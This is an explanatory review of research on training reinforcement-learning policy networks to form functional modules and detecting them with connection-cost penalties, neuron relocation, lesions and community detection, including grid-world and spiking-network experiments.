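# Inducing and Detecting Functional Modules in Reinforcement-Learning Policy Networks

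## Policy networks, modules and three kinds of evidence

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In many current systems, a neural network called the policy network picks the actions. After training, it is a large collection of numbers, and it is hard to tell directly from them how the network makes a choice. Some researchers try to make such networks easier to understand by training them to divide into semi-independent parts, or modules. They then look for the modules with algorithms from network science and disable them one at a time to learn what each one does. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) took all of these steps on small grid worlds in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. Establishing whether the resulting parts really work independently is harder than it looks, partly because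 of the arithmetic that turns a network's outputs into actions.

### The agent and its two networks

At each step, an agent receives an observation and picks an action, and its environment returns a reward and the next observation, until the episode ends. An episode's total reward is called its return. In the simplest environments used by Soligo and colleagues, an agent moves one square at a time across a 4×4 grid towards a goal or a key, and the observation lists the coordinates of the objects relative to the agent. Reaching the goal or key earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so the mean return over many episodes is also the success rate.

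The policy network (or actor) takes the observation and produces one raw score for each action, its logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The agent then draws its action from these probabilities. Training usually also involves a value network (or critic), which takes the same observation and estimates how much reward is still to come. The value network helps the policy network learn but is not used to choose actions after training, so a study of how an agent decides can omit it.

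Most of the grid-world work trains agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The agent runs its current policy for a batch of steps. For each step, the algorithm estimates an advantage $A$, which is roughly how much better things went after the action than the value network had estimated. It then adjusts the policy network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and updates the value network on the same data. One batch is weak evidence for a large change of policy, so PPO takes the ratio $r$ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of $\min(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A)$. As Schulman, Wolski, Dhariwal and colleagues explain in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$.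 The grid-world study uses $\epsilon = 0.2$, so if an action had probability 0.25 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.30 does not increase the objective further. The objective has no term for the network's internal organisation, so any modules have to come from the task, the architecture or something the researchers add.

### From a network to a graph

A feed-forward network arranges its neurons in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the activities in the previous layer, adds a constant, and in the hidden layers passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. In the corresponding graph, each neuron is a node and each connection is an edge whose value is the absolute value of the connection's weight. The policy networks of Soligo and colleagues start with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, so there are 1,024 edges between those two layers alone.

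The conversion loses a fair amount of information. Signals in the network run from input to output, but as *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) notes, most researchers treat the graph as undirected for simplicity. The conversion also drops the signs of the weights. And the graph doesn't record which neurons are active while the agent plays, so an edge from a neuron that almost never fires counts as much as an equally heavy edge from one that fires often.

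A module might be a better unit of explanation than a neuron because a large network has too many neurons to explain one by one, and a single neuron often responds to a mixture of things with no simple meaning. A person could keep a handful of modules in mind and check them if each had a job describable in a phrase like "moves along the horizontal axis".

### Three senses of "modular"

A network's graph is structurally modular when neurons are strongly connected within groups and weakly connected between them. This is usually measured with the modularity score Q, which compares the connection weight inside the groups with the weight expected there in a random graph where each node keeps its total connection weight. Two groups with equal total connection weight and no connections between them score 0.5.

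A network is functionally modular when groups of its neurons each do a distinct job. The idea comes from psychology, where Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, revived the view that many different kinds of mechanism lie behind mental life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features that Fodor attributed to modules, including domain specificity (the module deals with one kind of input) and informational encapsulation (it has little access to information held elsewhere). Others, such as fast processing, have no obvious counterpart in a small policy network. *Modularity in cognition* (2006) argues for a broader concept based on functional specialisation alone, which is closer to what researchers usually look for in neural networks.

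Two modules are causally independent if changing one leaves the input-output behaviour of the other unchanged on the same inputs. This is close to the definition in Sternberg (2001), *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, where two parts of a process are modules if and only if they are separately modifiable. As evidence, Sternberg asks for "selective influence", where one manipulation changes part A but not part B, and another changes B but not A.

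These are easy to confuse. Soligo and colleagues describe functional modularity as components with "a level of independence and specialisation in their function", which combines a claim about independence with a separate claim about specialisation.

Structural modularity does not guarantee functional specialisation. A network could consist of two disconnected halves that compute the same thing, which would give it a high Q but no division of labour. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found something similar in trained networks. They built recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activity back into themselves) out of two modules of 25 neurons. Each module received its own image of a handwritten digit, and in principle the modules only had to exchange about one bit to solve the task. This design should strongly favour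 specialisation. Yet at Q just above 0.4, when only about one in nine of the possible connections between the modules was present, three different measures showed only weak specialisation. Specialisation rose steeply only when Q was near its maximum of 0.5. The result shows that high Q does not always bring specialisation, but these networks classified digits and did not control an agent, so it does not establish what happens in any particular policy network.

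Distinct functions can also exist without distinct groups of neurons. Suppose one neuron's activity is dx + dy and another's is dx − dy, where dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical distances to a goal. Neither neuron is specialised, but their sum depends only on dx and their difference only on dy. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for this kind of arrangement in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. For one pair of tasks with nothing in common, they scored how selectively they could damage each task while sparing the other. In networks with a smooth, saturating activation function (tanh), disabling groups of neurons scored 0.00, while disabling directions in the space of joint activity, after a suitable linear transformation, scored 0.47. A method that sorts neurons into groups would completely miss this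 structure. The 0.47 is still lower than the 0.59 reached by disabling groups of neurons in networks with a different activation function.

Two parts of a network can also have different functions without being causally independent. Suppose one group of neurons locates the nearest obstacle and passes the result to another group that scores the possible moves. The groups do different jobs, but disabling the first still changes the scores for the same observation. Sternberg considers distinct function and independence closely related, because if two parts serve different functions, it is plausible that one can change without the other. Sternberg's approach would allow these two groups to count as modules, since the scoring procedure itself may be intact. Causal independence on the same inputs is a stricter requirement.

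The wiring alone is sufficient evidence in one case, when no path leads from any neuron in one module to the outputs of another. Interfering with the first module then cannot change the second's outputs on a given observation, so no experiment is needed. Weak connections do not guarantee this, as a small worked example shows.

### Why action frequencies mislead

An agent sits two squares to the left of its goal and one square below it, so dx = 2 and dy = 1. Its simple policy sets the logits to right = dx, left = −dx, up = dy and down = −dy, which here gives 2, −2, 1 and −1. One module handles the horizontal axis and the other the vertical, with no connection between them. The softmax gives "right" a probability of about 0.70 and "up" about 0.26.

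Disabling the horizontal module by setting both of its logits to zero raises the probability of "up" from 0.26 to 0.53. The vertical module is unchanged, with logits still at 1 and −1, even though the new probability makes it look as though its behaviour has changed. The probability of "up" rises because the probabilities must add up to one, so when "right" loses its large share, the other actions divide it among them.

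The odds of "up" against "down" give a better reading. When one probability is divided by the other, the denominator of the softmax cancels:

$$\frac{p(\text{up})}{p(\text{down})} = e^{z_{\text{up}} - z_{\text{down}}}$$

This comes to $e^2$, about 7.4, both before and after the intervention. In the reverse experiment, setting the vertical logits to zero leaves the odds of "right" against "left" at $e^4$ but raises the probability of "right" from 0.70 to 0.78.

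Now suppose the horizontal logits come from a hidden unit h whose activity equals dx, so that h = 2, right = h and left = −h. This doesn't change the agent's behavior. If h also connects to "up" with a weight of 0.5, the modules share a unit. The "up" logit becomes dy + 0.5h = 2, and the odds of "up" against "down" rise to $e^3$, about 20. Setting h to zero returns the odds to 7.4.

| Network | Condition | p(right) | p(up) | p(down) | Odds, up to down |
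|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Intact | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 7.4 |
| Separate modules | Horizontal logits at zero | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 7.4 |
| Shared unit | Intact | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Shared unit | Shared unit at zero | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 7.4 |

Counting only how often the agent moves up would suggest the wrong network has interacting modules, because the frequency doubles in the network with independent modules and barely changes, from 0.48 to 0.53, in the network where the modules interact. The graph is not much help either, because the added connection responsible for a 63% drop in the odds accounts for only 9% of the total weight. Adding it lowers Q from 0.48 to 0.39, so the network still splits into two fairly clear groups.

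The numbers above all refer to a single observation. In real experiments, disabling a module also changes where the agent goes. Once the agent with the disabled horizontal module reaches the goal's row, dy is zero, so all four logits are zero and every action has a probability of 0.25. Action frequencies counted over whole episodes mix this effect with the direct effects of disabling the module. Soligo and colleagues report their interventions as action frequencies over 10,000 episodes, so those figures need careful reading.

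Odds can miss the effect of a shared unit. A unit that raised the logits for "up" and "down" by the same amount would make vertical moves more likely overall without changing the odds between them. A sound test therefore has to compare the logits themselves, on the same observations, with and without the intervention.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

The evidence on modules in policy networks comes from training comparisons, measurements and interventions, and a single paper often contains all of them.

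In a training comparison, researchers train some networks with an added condition, such as a penalty on long connections, and others without it. If the networks with the penalty reliably divide into groups across several random starting points and the others do not, the penalty is a cause of the division. But a penalty tends to have several effects at once. It can shrink the weights, remove many connections and lower the return, so finding out which effect matters takes further runs that leave out one at a time. Even a perfect comparison explains only where the groups came from, not what they do.

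Measurements describe a network as it is. An algorithm can divide the graph of weights into groups, or group neurons whose activities rise and fall together. The weights provide evidence about structural modularity, while activity gives hints about function that depend heavily on the agent's environment. If the goal always lay on a diagonal from the agent, so that dx and dy were always equal, the two disconnected modules of the worked example would be perfectly correlated, and an analysis of activity would report one module. Béna and Goodman illustrate the limits of correlation with a comparison from neuroscience, in which an image of a car's speedometer gives the speed but explains very little about what moves the car.

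Of these, only interventions test causal independence directly. Researchers disable or alter part of the network (a lesion), or they keep one part, remove the rest and check whether that part can still do its task (a retention test). The strongest common pattern is a double dissociation, where damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a different part does the reverse. Béna and Goodman caution that in brain research even double dissociations can mislead when they rest on single lesions.

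What the researchers measure afterwards also matters. Sternberg distinguishes pure measures, which reflect one part of a process, from composite measures, to which several parts contribute. The probability of "up" is a composite measure because it depends on every logit. In the worked example, transforming the same data into the odds of "up" against "down" gives a pure measure of the vertical module. Composite measures can be misleading. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a reply to a later article by Sternberg, shows that when there is only one measure, a single module can reproduce even elaborate patterns of results, including a "cross-over", where the effect of one factor reverses depending on another. It recommends taking more than one measure.

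Evidence is much easier to collect from a policy network than from a human subject, because researchers can read every logit exactly and present the same observation as often as they like. Psychologists have to work with noisy reaction times and brain scans.

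## Training experiments that penalise long connections

Neither the PPO objective nor a fully connected architecture favours keeping related neurons together. The neurons within a layer are interchangeable, so swapping two of them along with all their connections doesn't change the function the network computes. In brains, position matters because a long connection between neurons takes up space, uses energy and delays the signal. Several groups of researchers have therefore given artificial neurons positions and added a penalty for long connections to the training objective. They hoped that neurons that work together would end up close to each other, with few connections to the rest.

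The idea of penalising long connections comes from research on evolution. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012), Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved small networks, selecting some for performance alone and others for both performance and low connection cost. The second group became more modular and adapted faster to new environments. These networks were less modular on a task that required combining information from every input than on a task with separable parts, so the cost seems partly to bring out structure already in the task. Modularity also rose when the cost was based on the number of connections instead of their length, so having few connections may be enough.

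### Brain-inspired modular training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, brought the connection cost to gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers a loss. They called their method brain-inspired modular training. It arranges each layer's neurons in a row, spaced evenly across a width $A$, and stacks the rows a height $y_*$ apart. The length of a connection is

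$$d = A\,|\Delta x| + y_*$$

where $\Delta x$ is the horizontal gap between the two neurons as a fraction of the row's width. Training then minimises the usual prediction error plus a penalty

$$\lambda \sum d\,|w|$$

summed over all the weights $w$, with a similar term for the constants that the neurons add. The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $A$ is zero, all connections have the same length and the penalty reduces to L1 regularisation, a standard technique that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and pushes many of them to zero. In one set of experiments $A$ was 2 and $y_*$ was 0.1, so a connection across the full width cost about 21 times as much as an equally strong connection to the neuron directly opposite.

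The penalty alone often leaves long connections in place. If a useful connection joins two neurons at opposite ends of their rows, gradient descent can reduce its connection cost only by weakening it, which hurts performance. The method therefore also swaps neurons every 200 training steps. The algorithm ranks the neurons in each layer by the total absolute weight of their connections and takes the top few (six in some experiments, 30 in others). For each of these, it finds the swap within the layer that would lower the connection cost most, and makes the swap if the cost would fall. The swaps change only the neurons' positions, so the network's outputs stay the same.

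Liu and colleagues tested the method mostly on problems with a known structure. In one, a network had to compute $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1 + x_3)^3$ at the same time. The two formulas share no inputs, and the trained network split into two parallel modules, each connected only to its own inputs. In another, the outputs were $x_1^2$, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$. The network computed each square once, in three active neurons of a middle layer, and reused the results. The penalty therefore doesn't force a network into separate parts when sharing is more efficient.

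A third problem suggests that branches can be separate in the wiring without having separate functions. The network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, and training produced three parallel branches. Disabling one branch cut the accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the branch. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but if each branch could find the answer alone, the remaining two would still produce it. It seems more likely that each branch supplies part of the evidence for every answer.

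The arrangement of the modules is also sensitive to the initial weights. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to these weights visibly changed the final network for the remainder problem, although it kept its tree-like shape. Different random seeds also gave different patterns, usually with an odd number of modules. Claims about what this kind of training produces therefore need evidence from several runs.

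Performance fell little or not at all on most of these tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, and accuracy on three other tasks stayed at 100%. The loss on the formulas grew more in relative terms, in one case about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, though both values are tiny. All of these were small supervised problems, where the correct output is known for each input, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works at larger scale.

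Two later studies tested the method further, again without reinforcement learning. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied it to recurrent networks with 400 hidden neurons on a 20×20 grid, trained on 20 cognitive tasks modelled on animal experiments. They grouped the neurons by how much their activity varied in each task and checked whether members of a group were neighbours on the grid. The groups were far more clustered than in 10,000 random shuffles of the neurons' positions when networks were trained with the distance penalty and swaps, but not when they were trained with L1 or no penalty. The method also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than L1 on the grid, and a similar one when the neurons were arranged in a single row.

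This is good evidence that function and location can come to match, but weaker evidence about modularity in the wiring, because neurons in an ordinary or L1 network have arbitrary positions and could not have shown spatial clusters however modular their connections were. A fairer test would rearrange the L1 network's neurons after training to shorten its connections, and then compare the clusters.

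In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) compared five ways of training a digit classifier: no penalty, L1, L1 with distance weighting, L1 with swaps, and the full method. Nainani then searched each network for neurons that detect circles by copying a neuron's activity from a run on an image of an 8 into a run on an image of a 3, and measuring how far this moved the outputs towards those for the 8. According to Nainani, the full method produced better and sparser circuits (small subnetworks responsible for a task) and made the search faster. But the comparison uses only one trained network per method. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the images 50 times, so they don't capture differences between training runs, which are large enough to matter given how sensitive the method is to its starting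 point.

### Adapting the method to a policy network

Supervised training gives a network the correct output for every input. A reinforcement-learning agent gets a sparser signal, and its training data change as its policy changes, so it was unclear whether it could still learn with a penalty on wiring. *Examining Bio-Inspired Approaches for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Mastikhina, 2024) had already included limits on wire length among four biologically inspired changes to agents that have to keep learning.

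Soligo and colleagues used the penalty specifically to produce modules. They first posted their paper in January 2025 as *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, and revised it in June before its publication at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In the revision they changed the penalty, shrank the network and added tasks, so the versions are best treated as two related experiments. The steps below follow the published version unless otherwise stated.

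The agents play three tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In "dynamic obstacles", the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding three balls, each of which takes a random step whenever the agent moves. Hitting a ball ends the episode. The observation consists of eight numbers, two for the goal and two for each ball, and the actions are left, right, up and down. In "go to key", the agent has to reach the correct key. The third task extends dynamic obstacles to a three-dimensional grid and lets the agent move along the third axis. The researchers repeated training with 10 random seeds.

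#### The connection cost

Each layer is again a row of evenly spaced neurons, this time with rows of width 1 placed a distance of 1 apart. The straight-line distance $d$ between two connected neurons runs from 1, when they are directly opposite each other, to about $\sqrt{2} = 1.414$, when they are at opposite ends. The cost added to the PPO loss is

$$L_{cc} = \lambda_{cc} \sum \log\big(1 + (d - d_s)\,|w|\big)$$

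with an offset $d_s$ of 0.95 and the sum running over all connections.

The offset makes the penalty depend more strongly on distance. Without it, the penalty on a weight of 1 would be $\log 2 = 0.693$ at distance 1 and $\log 2.414 = 0.881$ at distance 1.414, only 27% more. Subtracting 0.95 from each distance changes these penalties to $\log 1.05 = 0.049$ and $\log 1.464 = 0.381$, so the penalty is nearly eight times as large for the longest connection as for the shortest. Liu and colleagues achieved a similar contrast by placing their rows close together.

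The printed formula has a plus sign in front of the offset, which doesn't fit the paper's range of distances, from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$. Adding 0.95 would raise the two penalties to 1.082 and 1.213, which are only 12% apart, so the penalty would be less sensitive to distance than with no offset. The plus sign is probably a misprint, and the figures of 0.049 and 0.381 come from subtracting the offset instead. The paper names a code repository, BIXRL, and the training code would show which sign the experiments used.

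The logarithm changes how the penalty treats several weak connections compared with one strong one. Leaving distance aside, a single weight of 1 costs $\log(1 + 1) = 0.693$, while two weights of 0.5 cost $2\log(1.5) = 0.811$. L1 treats them alike, since the absolute weights add up to 1 in both cases. The logarithmic version therefore gives the network a reason to route a signal through one connection and drop the other. It also shrinks large weights less. With $c = d - d_s$, the pressure on a weight is

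$$\frac{\partial}{\partial |w|}\log(1 + c|w|) = \frac{c}{1 + c|w|}$$

which falls as the weight grows, whereas the pressure from an L1 penalty stays constant.

The penalty favours a few strong connections mainly when the connections are long. Between neurons directly opposite each other, where $c$ is 0.05, two weights of 0.5 are penalised only about 1% more than one weight of 1. For the longest connections, the difference is about 9%. Between close neighbours, the penalty therefore behaves almost exactly like a weak L1 penalty unless the weights are large.

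#### Relocation, pruning and fine-tuning

The penalty needs to be paired with relocation, which can shorten connections without changing what the network computes. Suppose neurons P and Q stand at the left and right ends of one row, and R and S at the left and right ends of the next. P has a connection of weight 1 to S, and Q has one to R, so the two connections cross and their combined penalty is 0.763. If R and S swap places, the connections run straight down and the penalty falls to 0.098. Gradient descent could reach the same penalty by gradually removing the crossed connections and growing straight ones, but on the way the network would compute something different and probably do worse at the task.

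A neuron has many connections on both sides, and a swap that shortens some may lengthen others, so the algorithm compares the total connection cost. At fixed intervals it adds up the absolute weights going into and out of each neuron and selects the 10 neurons with the highest sums in each layer. For each of these, it calculates the connection cost after a swap with every other neuron in the layer, then makes the best swap if it lowers the cost. In a layer of 32 neurons this means up to 310 trial swaps. The first version describes relocation only for the hidden layers, but the networks in its figures also show the inputs and actions in a new order, with the horizontal coordinates on the same side as the left and right moves. Relocation must therefore have covered the inputs and outputs too, as it does by default in the original method.

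Soligo and colleagues raise the penalty between 20% and 30% of the way through training, so the agent can begin to learn the task before the penalty reaches full strength. After this stage, they prune the network with a threshold of 1%, removing parameters that contribute almost nothing. They then fine-tune the network without the penalty so the remaining weights can recover, since the penalty had held them below the best values for the task.

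The paper is inconsistent about how long these stages last. The main text gives 4 million frames (steps in the environment) of training followed by 2 million of fine-tuning. The appendix gives a split of 80% to 20%, which would be 4.8 million and 1.2 million frames if the total were the same. Anyone reproducing the results would have to choose between the two, and the choice could affect the return, because an agent can regain lost performance during fine-tuning.

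### Modules for each axis of movement

With a strong enough penalty, the policy networks divided into modules that matched the axes of movement. In the two-dimensional tasks, one module led to the left and right actions and another to up and down. The three-dimensional task added a module for the third axis. When Soligo and colleagues disabled a module to check its role, moves along the corresponding axis became much rarer.

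The first version of the study shows most clearly how the division depends on the penalty. Soligo and colleagues trained agents on dynamic obstacles at many penalty strengths, with 10 seeds each, and calculated the modularity score Q. Without a penalty, Q averaged 0.12. The networks looked divided into two modules once Q reached about 0.4. Some seeds reached this level from a penalty factor of 0.0004, and all did above 0.0014. At 0.0014 the mean Q was about 0.53, 340% above the baseline. (Q can exceed 0.5 here because the scoring algorithm often splits the two visible modules further.) This graded response, repeated across seeds, is strong evidence that the penalty causes the division.

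In the networks of the first version, both modules read many of the same input coordinates, and they separate only in the second and third layers of weights. They share inputs because each module controls moves along one axis but needs the balls' coordinates on both. For example, a ball one column to the right blocks a move to the right only if it is also in the agent's row, so the module that controls horizontal moves also needs the balls' vertical coordinates.

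Modules can share inputs and still be causally independent, as long as no connections run between them after the first layer of weights. A drawing of the network is not enough to show this. Liu and colleagues point out that their own graphs, drawn in the same style, include every weight and look sparse because very thin lines are invisible. Pruning makes independence easier to check, since a pruned connection is exactly zero and anyone can list the ones that remain.

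### What the modules cost

The modular agents reach their goal somewhat less often than agents trained with plain PPO. At the penalty strengths where modules emerge, Soligo and colleagues report that the return, which equals the success rate here, is lower by 11.4%, 12.5% and 0.8% in the three tasks. The modular networks have 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters. A network for the two-dimensional obstacle task starts with 1,476 weights and constants, so a reduction in this range would leave roughly 50 to 160, few enough for a person to inspect one by one.

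Training takes 17% longer. In the first version the increase was 23%, mostly from calculating the penalty, and relocation added little. The increase is negligible in absolute terms for such small networks, as each agent took less than three minutes to train on a single graphics card.

| | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a weight | Proportional to size and distance | Logarithmic, with an offset of 0.95 |
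| Tasks | Dynamic obstacles | Dynamic obstacles, go to key, 3D dynamic obstacles |
| Hidden layers | 2 layers of 64 neurons | 2 layers of 32 neurons |
| Training | 5 million frames | 4 million frames, then 2 million of fine-tuning (main text) |
| Fall in return | 13.7% to 20.6% | 11.4%, 12.5% and 0.8% |
| Parameters removed | 85% | 89% to 96.5% |
| Extra training time | 23% | 17% |

The losses are lower in the published version, but the table can't show why because too much changed between the versions. The logarithm, the fine-tuning and the smaller network could each have contributed. The ranges also describe different things, because in the first version 13.7% is the loss when modules first appear in some seeds and 20.6% is the mean loss once they appear in all of them, whereas the published figures come from three different tasks.

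Most of the loss in return probably comes from having fewer connections, and little of it from making them short. Soligo and colleagues found in the first version that the return fell in much the same way when they increased an ordinary L1 penalty. Networks trained with either L1 or the connection cost could lose up to 90% of their parameters without a drop in return, while agents trained with plain PPO began to get worse beyond 10%. The small size of the modular networks therefore comes from penalising weights in general, and L1 would produce it without any neuron positions.

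Very strong penalties make the agents fail. In the first version, the return, Q and the connection cost all levelled off between penalty factors of 0.0016 and 0.0026, and the return began to collapse at 0.0028. Soligo and colleagues interpret the plateau as a limit on how sparse the network can become and still do the task. The useful range is fairly narrow, since modules appeared in every seed only above 0.0014, half the value at which the collapse began. Someone applying the method to a new task would have to search for this range, training several agents at each penalty factor they tried.

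The loss of return also makes the modules less useful as an explanation. They describe the agent trained with the penalty, whose policy differs from the one PPO would otherwise have found and performs slightly worse. They are little help in understanding how an ordinary agent solves the same task. If a 12% lower success rate is unacceptable in an application, the developers would deploy the ordinary agent, whose network would be as hard to interpret as before.

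### What distance weighting and relocation contribute

The first version compared four networks trained with L1 alone, L1 with relocation, distance weighting alone, and distance weighting with relocation. Only the last separated clearly into two bundles when drawn, and Soligo and colleagues concluded that both distance weighting and relocation were necessary. But relocation moves the neurons in the drawing, so it makes any network look tidier. Under a plain L1 penalty, this is its only effect, because the penalty doesn't depend on the neurons' positions and a swap changes neither the loss nor the direction of the next training step. Since the same network could look tangled or neatly separated depending only on where its neurons were placed, the comparison is better evidence of how easy the drawings are to read than of how modular the networks are.

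The published version replaces the visual judgement with two measurements that don't depend on position. Isolation is the share of the weight on a module's connections that lies inside the module. Correlation alignment measures how closely the modules found in the weights match groups of neurons whose activities vary together. Soligo and colleagues found that distance weighting and relocation both raise isolation, but only distance weighting raises correlation alignment.

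Any real effect of relocation on isolation must come through the distance-weighted penalty. A swap that brings connected neurons closer reduces the penalty on the connections between them, so they can grow stronger while the long connections to other groups continue to shrink. This would produce cleaner boundaries in the weights without necessarily changing which neurons are active together. An early result from Liu and colleagues is consistent with this. On a small regression problem, they could prune networks trained with distance-weighted L1 but no swapping as effectively as those trained with the full method, so swapping added no measurable benefit there.

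Distance weighting appears to increase modularity more than L1 does in other kinds of network too. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) describes networks that learn the positions of their neurons during training. When the penalty depended on distance, modularity kept rising as the researchers strengthened it. When the penalty ignored distance, modularity also rose at first, but peaked before the strongest penalty they tried. This partly reconciles the ablations with Clune, Mouret and Lipson's finding that penalising the number of connections was enough to produce modularity. Sparsity can produce some modularity by itself, and penalising distance can increase it further, although none of these comparisons outside the grid worlds involved a reinforcement-learning agent.

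The choice of tasks is a more serious gap in the grid-world evidence. All three tasks have actions that fall into pairs along perpendicular axes, so they cannot show what the penalty does to a policy without such a division. An early trial on the video game Pong did produce a single module, but it used only one seed. Clune, Mouret and Lipson included a task that needed all its inputs at once. A grid world in which every good move depended on all the coordinates together would provide the same check for policy networks. If the agents still split into separate modules there, the axis modules would be much weaker evidence that the method recovers the structure of a task.

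## Training experiments with sparsity, noise, competition and local learning rules

The connection cost pushes a network towards both fewer and shorter connections. Other researchers have tried plain sparsity, noise, competition between groups of neurons, or rules that adjust each connection from mostly local information. If some of these pressures also produce modules, then modules can form without neurons being assigned positions. Much of this work uses supervised learning, so its results are stronger evidence about neural networks in general than about agents.

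Experiments with simulated evolution gave an early hint that distance isn't essential to modularity. A cost based on length could favour modules because the inputs that each module needs lie close together. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* tested this by randomising the input coordinates, and the evolved networks still reached a Q of 0.35, not significantly different from networks with the original layout. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that connection costs also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy. Without a cost, hierarchy did not evolve even on tasks with a hierarchical structure. However, this kind of evolution selects whole networks by their scores, whereas PPO adjusts weights after each batch of actions.

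### Communities in spiking agents

In *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026) trained reinforcement-learning agents whose neurons have no positions and communicate through brief pulses, or spikes. They divided each network into communities and fixed their roles in advance. A controller community receives the observation, and each action has its own community. Some networks also have latent communities, which lesions later showed to act mostly as a sink for the controller's activity. The action communities race each other with their spikes, and the agent takes the winner's action.

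#### The map equation

The pressure towards modularity comes from the map equation, a formula from network science. Imagine a walker who moves from neuron to neuron, taking each outgoing connection with a probability proportional to its weight. Someone recording the walk in binary code can save space by giving each community its own codebook. This contains a codeword for each neuron inside the community and one for leaving it. A separate index lists the communities, and the recorder uses it whenever the walker enters a new one. The average length of the record, in bits per step, is

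$$L = q\,H(Q) + \sum_i p_i\,H(P_i)$$

Here $q$ is the share of steps on which the walker changes community, and $p_i$ is how often the recorder uses the codebook of community $i$. $H(Q)$ and $H(P_i)$ are the average codeword lengths in the index and in that codebook, assuming the most efficient code.

In a network of eight neurons split into two communities of four, where the walker visits all eight equally often, a single codebook needs 3 bits to name each neuron. The two-level code needs only 2.58 bits per step if the walker leaves its community on one step in ten, but 3.88 bits if it leaves on half of its steps, because the code must then include many more exits and entries. A short code therefore means that the walker mostly stays within communities.

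Network scientists normally keep the graph fixed and search for the communities that minimize $L$. Ramavarapu and colleagues instead fix the communities and change the weights to make $L$ small. Their method can strengthen a division that the researchers chose but, unlike the penalty in the grid-world experiments, it can't discover one.

#### The learning rule

The rule is called Map-STDP, after spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a family of rules that strengthen a connection when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one. In each frame of the environment, the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ changes by

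$$\Delta W_{ij} = \eta\,\delta\,e_{ij} \;-\; \lambda M_j\,(o_{ij} - \bar{e}_j)\,c_{ij} \;-\; \epsilon\,(d_j - 1)\,\frac{\pi_j W_{ij}}{d_j}$$

The first term trains the network on the task. The error $\delta$ plays the same role as the advantage in PPO, $e_{ij}$ is a fading record of how much the connection contributed to the chosen action, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. When the outcome is better than expected, connections that favoured the action grow stronger.

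The second term shapes the communities. Here, $c_{ij}$ is the change in neuron $i$'s spikes caused by neuron $j$, and $o_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ is outside $j$'s community and 0 if it is inside. $\bar{e}_j$ is the share of $j$'s traffic that leaves the community. If this share is 30%, the bracket equals 0.7 for connections that leave the community, which the rule weakens, and −0.3 for connections within it, which the rule strengthens. For inhibitory neurons, which make others less likely to fire, $c_{ij}$ is negative and the effects reverse.

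$M_j$ is the number of bits added per unit of extra traffic out of $j$'s community. In the example with eight neurons, it is 2.6 bits when the walker leaves on every second step and 4.5 bits when it leaves on one step in ten, so the penalty per unit of outgoing traffic rises as the walker leaves less often. The factor $\lambda$ scales the whole term.

The third term keeps each neuron's total outgoing weight $d_j$ close to 1. Here $\pi_j$ is the neuron's share of the activity and $\epsilon$ is the strength of the correction. The term scales all of the neuron's outgoing weights by the same factor, so it doesn't affect where the walker goes.

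The second term does not apply to the controller's outgoing connections. These all lead out of the controller's community, so applying the term to them would cut the action communities off from the observation.

#### Returns in three regimes

Ramavarapu and colleagues compared three ways of obtaining communities. In the partial regime, each pair of neurons has a 50% chance of being connected at the start if both are in the same community and a 5% chance otherwise, and training omits the structural term. The dynamic regime adds this term. The sealed regime omits it and has no connections between communities except those from the controller.

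The first experiments used CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and can earn a return of up to 500. Each combination of regime and neuron model had 20 random seeds and 1,500 episodes. The table gives the mean return over all of training.

| Neuron model | Partial | Dynamic | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow (continuous activity, no spikes) | 336 | 357 | 388 |
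| Branching (forgets its input after each step) | 117 | 204 | 201 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 103 | 168 | 196 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 194 | 276 | 271 |

The dynamic and partial regimes differ only in the structural term, so the gains of 65 to 87 points in the three spiking models are good evidence that the term helps. In the flow model, the gain is 21 points and could easily be chance. Also, only 15 of the 20 dynamic runs in that model solved the task, compared with all 20 partial runs.

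Leaving out the connections between communities works about as well as the structural term in two of the spiking models and better in the quadratic one. If it is already known which neurons belong together, omitting these connections from the start could therefore replace the structural term.

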